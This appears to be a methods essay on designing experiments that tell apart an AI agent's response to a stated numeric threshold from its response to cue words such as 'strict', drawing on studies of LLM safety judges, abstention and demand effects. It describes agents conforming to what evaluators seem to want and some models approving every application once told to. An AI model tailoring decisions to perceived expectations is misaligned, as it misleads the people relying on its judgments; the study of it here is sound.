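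Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that read a safety policy and judge whether an agent's actions were safe. To check that the reworded policies kept their meaning, three annotators compared each one with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and the threshold it implied. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt. In a threshold study, the annotators should also not know the hypothesis, since someone who hopes to find a label effect might judge certain wordings too generously or too harshly.

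The evaluator can then treat the agent's approval rate as a sum of several influences:

approval rate = baseline + value + label + (value × label) + wording + case + noise

Here "value" is the effect of the threshold's number, and "label" is the effect of a name such as "strict". The product term lets the label's effect vary with the number. "Wording" covers the rest of the sentence, "case" covers differences between files, and "noise" is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. For single yes-or-no decisions, analysts usually fit the same terms to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%.

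The evaluator chooses the numbers and labels because they are the subject of the study. The wordings and files are samples from many equally suitable ones, so the analysis should treat them as random effects. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the mistake of ignoring such variation, which psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. The analysis then attributes the variation to other terms, which can make an effect look larger or more certain than it is.

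Suppose "strict" lowers approvals by 15 points on average, but the drop varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. An estimate from one wording then has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many files the agent reviews. With 16 wordings, the part of the error that comes from wording falls to 10/√16, or 2.5 points. Using the same sentence templates in every condition also helps, because if a template raises approvals equally in every condition, its effect cancels out of the comparison.

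The evaluator also needs to repeat some prompts unchanged. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in models' scores into item difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and differences between runs. Without repeated runs, the evaluator cannot separate the last two, and the apparent effect of the prompt is only an upper limit on its true effect.

### How much do results vary with wording?

*BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, shows why the repeats matter. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five equivalent phrasings of the question. In 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once across the five. On a subset of 320 combinations, answers changed in 6.25% when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, and in 10.5% on average when they used three different wordings. By this comparison,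 the wording accounts for only about 4 of the 10.5 percentage points. The 17.1% figure is higher partly because five wordings give an answer more chances to change than three.

Weng and colleagues found a similar problem. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when they reworded the policy and 6.8% when the policy stayed identical, a difference that was not statistically significant. For three other small models, equivalent rewordings changed between 3.5% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. The largest effects of single kinds of rewording were about 9 points, from moving an exception to the front of the policy, and about 10 points, from rearranging sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no changes beyond the usual variation.

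Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five models, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe". This meaningful change had a much larger effect than the meaningless ones in Weng and colleagues' own figures, although they conclude that the judges respond to both kinds with comparable strength. The strict and lenient policies differed in phrases such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations", and neither gave a number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the judges applied a different standard to the evidence or reacted to the policies' tone.

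Wording can matter far more in smaller models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to abstain from a factual question if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, but on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the rule. An evaluator's choice between those paraphrases would therefore change the measured abstention rate more than threefold.

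Training a model to follow thresholds did not make it robust to wording. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples in which the right decision depended on the threshold. At a 75% threshold, the trained model answered only about 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered at least 93%.

### What a faithful paraphrase leaves in place

A faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of the threshold, but that meaning may itself cue the agent. "Strict", "rigorous" and "demanding" all suggest that the evaluator expects few approvals. If approvals fall under all three, the effect doesn't depend on a single word, but the agent may still be conforming to what the evaluator appears to want. Careful checking of the paraphrases makes this problem worse, because annotators who accept only those that imply the same threshold also preserve the hint about the expected result.

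Some rewordings can change the hint without changing the rule. "Approve a file only if you are at least 80% confident that it is fit" and "Approve every file unless your confidence that it is fit is below 80%" require the same decision at every level of confidence, but the first sounds like a request for few approvals and the second like a request for many. An agent that compares its confidence with 80% should make the same decisions under both wordings.

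When Weng and colleagues similarly put the conditions for a "safe" verdict before those for an "unsafe" one, three of the four small models shifted significantly towards "safe". They don't count these versions as fully equivalent, because the order also changed which verdict was the policy's default. The same concern applies to the two sentences about files if the agent has no clear level of confidence, since its choice may then depend on the default. The evaluator can reduce this problem by using files for which the agent has already stated its confidence.

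Annotators can also rate how strongly each wording suggests that its writer wants few approvals. If higher-rated wordings produce fewer approvals than lower-rated wordings with the same number, the hint is probably affecting the agent.

### Crossing the label with the number

Evaluators usually change the label and the number together, for example from "lenient: at least 60%" to "strict: at least 90%". They can separate the effects of the two by testing all four combinations of label and number on the same cases. In an invented example, an agent acts on the following shares of cases.

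| | Called "lenient" | Called "strict" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Threshold of 90% | 40% | 25% |

In the usual comparison, between a 60% threshold labelled lenient and a 90% threshold labelled strict, the rate drops by 45 points. Raising the number lowers the rate by 30 points under either label, and changing the label from lenient to strict lowers it by 15 points at either number. An evaluator who ran only this comparison and attributed the whole drop to the number would overstate the number's effect by half.

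Moon ran a crossed design of this kind. In place of a label, Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, averaged over the 12 versions.

| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line accounts for all of the rise in abstention from 24% in the top left cell to 92% in the bottom right. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells could therefore wrongly suggest that the models follow a higher threshold closely.

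An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for a further rise, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models whose rates with the line were 38% to 66%. These are all small or medium-sized open models. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the result may not hold for more capable agents.

Even in a crossed design, an agent may switch only because "90%" sounds demanding, so the evaluator still has to check that the cases that switched are those where the agent's earlier confidence was between 60% and 90%.

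### Interactions

The arithmetic in the invented example is simple because the label has the same effect at both numbers. Suppose instead that the agent acts on 10% of cases under "strict: at least 90%". The label now lowers the rate by 15 points when the threshold is 60% and by 30 points when it is 90%. The total drop is 60 points, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the number and the label. If the evaluator changes the number first, each accounts for 30 points, but if the label changes first, it accounts for 15 and the number for 45. The evaluator should report the label's effect at each number, along with the average.

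*AfriSyCo* (2026) found an interaction in a different setting. Models answered multiple-choice questions in African languages, and an English message named one of the options. The researchers varied whether the message was assertive and whether it included verification.

| Chose the named option | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Message not assertive | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Message assertive | 74.7% | 67.0% |

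Assertive wording raised the rate by about 21 points without verification and by 40 points with it, so the average of 30 points describes neither situation well. These figures combine three families of prompts, but *AfriSyCo* also reports each family separately, so readers can check whether one of them accounts for the result.

Some interactions come only from the limits of the percentage scale. If an agent acts on 5% of cases under "lenient: at least 90%", its rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points when the label changes to "strict", even if the label influences it as much as before. Evaluators should choose cases and thresholds that keep action rates well away from 0% and 100%.

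### Labels that contradict the number

A prompt that says "lenient: at least 90%" may look like a mistake or a test. The agent might ignore the label, ignore the number, or become more cautious because the instructions don't make sense. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary labels. The same objection applies to giving a psychology experiment the wrong name, which *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* lists as one of its two most urgent follow-up tests.

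The amount of damage depends on how the agent reacts. The next table compares the original example with two agents that react to the contradiction.

| Share of cases acted on | Lenient, 60% | Strict, 60% | Lenient, 90% | Strict, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction to the contradiction | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| Acts 10 points less often when label and number conflict | 70% | 45% | 30% | 25% |
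| Ignores the label when it conflicts with the number | 70% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25% |

In the second row, the label's effect is 25 points at the 60% threshold and 5 points at 90%. Its average effect is still 15 points, and the number's average effect is still 30. The contradiction lowers only the two mismatched cells, so the evaluator would see it as an interaction, and the averages would still be right.

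The results for the agent in the third row are harder to interpret. The label appears to lower the rate by 7.5 points at both thresholds, which is half its true effect, and there is no interaction from which the evaluator could detect the error. The evaluator can address this by running both thresholds without a label. If the unlabelled rates are 62.5% and 32.5%, they match those in the two mismatched cells, which suggests that the agent disregarded the label there.

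Evaluators can also make the mismatch less obvious by choosing a threshold where either label is plausible, such as 75%. They can then compare "lenient: at least 75%" with "strict: at least 75%" and leave out the extreme combinations. This comparison measures the label's effect at one realistic value. Evaluators should still read the transcripts for remarks about contradictory instructions, and ask fresh copies of the agent whether anything in the prompt looks wrong.

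### Labels that mean nothing

An agent may become more cautious under any label because a named procedure sounds official. To test this, the evaluator can add labels unrelated to strictness, such as "the Maple review" or "procedure T4". If approvals are 15 points lower under "strict" than under no label, and 10 points lower under "Maple", only about 5 points of the drop under "strict" come from the word's meaning. Using several such unrelated labels is safer, since any single word may have associations that the evaluator overlooked.

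A meaningless label can still affect results. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes to a safety policy, the judge models changed 2.5% to 10.5% of their verdicts. Some changes may be ordinary variation between runs, especially for GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest figure. But most went from "safe" to "unsafe", and random variation would not favour one direction so clearly. The judges may have treated the official-looking details as a sign that the policy was strict.

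Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) used a control of this kind in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They told four open models to play simple games in a risk-averse, selfish or otherwise specified way, and compared these instructions with a procedural baseline instruction. They could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity which instruction it had received, but only some instructions changed its choices. They note that the internal activity may reflect only the wording. Detecting the word "strict" in a model's internal activity would therefore not show that the word influences its decisions.

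### Bounding the effect with deliberate pressure

Crossing and paraphrasing try to separate the cue from the standard. The opposing requests that de Quidt and colleagues made to human subjects can instead show how much difference a cue could make. If the researcher pushes some subjects in each condition up and others down, the true treatment effect should lie between two limits:

lower limit = (treated, pushed down) − (control, pushed up)

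upper limit = (treated, pushed up) − (control, pushed down)

The *Online Appendix* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reports results from a dull task in which participants earned points. Without any added request, participants averaged 1,363 points with no bonus and 1,904 with a bonus of one cent per 100 points, a difference of 541. When the researchers used requests to push the two groups in opposite directions, the limits on this difference were 175 and 953 points. The bonus must therefore have raised effort, even if participants were partly trying to please the researchers, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

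For an agent, the control condition could be a 60% threshold and the treatment a 90% threshold. Suppose the agent acts on these shares of cases.

| | Pushed to act less | Pushed to act more |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60% (control) | 55% | 75% |
| Threshold of 90% (treated) | 25% | 42% |

The lower limit is 25 − 75 = −50 points, and the upper limit is 42 − 55 = −13 points. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the rate by between 13 and 50 points. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the drop is real needs the two conditions used to calculate the upper limit, which halves the number of runs.

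The limits are valid only if the agent, on average, does not move in the opposite direction to the request. The added request must also be at least as strong as the cue already in the prompt, since a weaker request can't offset it. And the request must not change the task itself. De Quidt and colleagues note that asking for a favour may be unsuitable in an experiment about generosity towards the experimenter. For a similar reason, it may be unsuitable for an agent whose job is to follow instructions. The agent can read "Please approve more files than you normally would" as a new standard, and if it obeys, it is doing a different task.

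Obedience can also make the limits too wide to be useful. If an agent's rates range from 35% to 95% at the lower threshold and from 5% to 65% at the higher one, the limits are −90 and +30 points, and the evaluator can't tell whether raising the threshold makes the agent act less or more often. An agent that always did what the prompt asked would give limits of −100 and +100. This could easily happen, since two of the eight models that Chun and Elkins tested approved every application once the prompt told them to.

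A weaker request, such as "we expect agents to approve more files under these instructions", gives narrower limits but may fail to outweigh the original cue. If each request shifts the rate by the same amount, the limits exclude zero only when that shift is less than half the measured effect, which means less than 15 points for a drop of 30 points. A short pilot will show whether the method is worth using with a given agent.

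### Fixing the prompts in advance

All of these designs give the evaluator many choices, and trying another prompt takes almost no effort. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the expected effect appears has selected for that effect, as Kumaran and colleagues partly did when they picked a wording that made Gemma respond to the threshold. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and recommend that researchers preregister their prompts. Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data.

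*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the researcher's choices. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. In her preregistration template, researchers report the exact text of every prompt, the exact model version and settings, the rules for excluding answers, and a history of the pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. The history matters because a researcher may have tried fifteen prompts and registered the only one that worked, which could have been by chance.

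Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their prompts and then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the prompts to fit it. To test this, they used prompts that led models to support false claims, for example that AI had written some peer reviews from 2020. Of the seven combinations of prompt and settings that had worked on the previous model, six failed on the next one.

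This is good protection for a general claim about language models, but it is less useful to an evaluator studying one particular agent. A label can have a real effect on one model and none on its successor, so a failure to replicate doesn't show that the first result was false. The evaluator can instead develop the study with one set of wordings and then test the agent with another set it has not yet seen.

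### A protocol for a small team

1. Choose 100 files whose correct classification is known. Have fresh copies of the agent state their confidence in each file, without mentioning a threshold. Make sure that many files fall between 60% and 90%, since these are the ones that should switch.
2. Write 16 sentence templates with gaps for a number and a label. Ask three people who don't know the hypothesis to check that they mean the same and to rate how strongly each one suggests that few approvals are wanted. Use four templates for the pilot and keep the other 12 for the main study.
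3. Preregister all the prompts, the model version, the pilot history, the planned analysis and the smallest label effect that would matter, for example 5 points. Moon similarly decided in advance how large an effect would count as a clear yes or a clear no.
4. Combine the two thresholds, 60% and 90%, with four labels: "lenient", "strict", a meaningless one and none. Give each file three of the 12 templates, the same three in all eight conditions, and start a new session for each decision. This makes 100 × 8 × 3 = 2,400 decisions. Repeat 400 of the prompts unchanged to measure the noise.
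5. Estimate the effects of the number, the label and their interaction, treating templates and files as random. Then check which files switched. Look especially for files that the agent rejected at 60% and approved at 90% under the same label and template. An agent that follows the rule and has a stable level of confidence would never do this, apart from noise.
6. If the pilot showed that the agent responds only moderately to requests, add the deliberate pushes and calculate the limits.

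The results could then support the following conclusions.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The number changes decisions on the files between 60% and 90%, and the label has almost no effect | Genuine sensitivity to the stated threshold |
| The number changes the total, but the files that switch are scattered | The agent treats the number as a general signal to be cautious |
| "Strict" lowers approvals at both numbers, and the meaningless label does not | The agent responds to what the label suggests, which could be demand compliance or a general reading of "strict" as "be careful" |
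| "Strict" and the meaningless label lower approvals equally | The agent reacts to the presence of a label and not to its meaning |
| The effect is large under some templates and absent under others | The result depends on wording, and the average says little about a new prompt |
| Neither the number nor the label has an effect | The agent ignores the standard, or its approval rate is too close to 0% or 100% to move |

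Several of these can be true of the same agent. In the invented example, the evaluator would report a drop of 30 points from the number and 15 from the label. If the files on which the agent's decision changed with the number also lay between the two thresholds, the agent would show both genuine sensitivity and a label effect. A user who wrote "strict" beside a number would then get fewer approvals than the number alone calls for.
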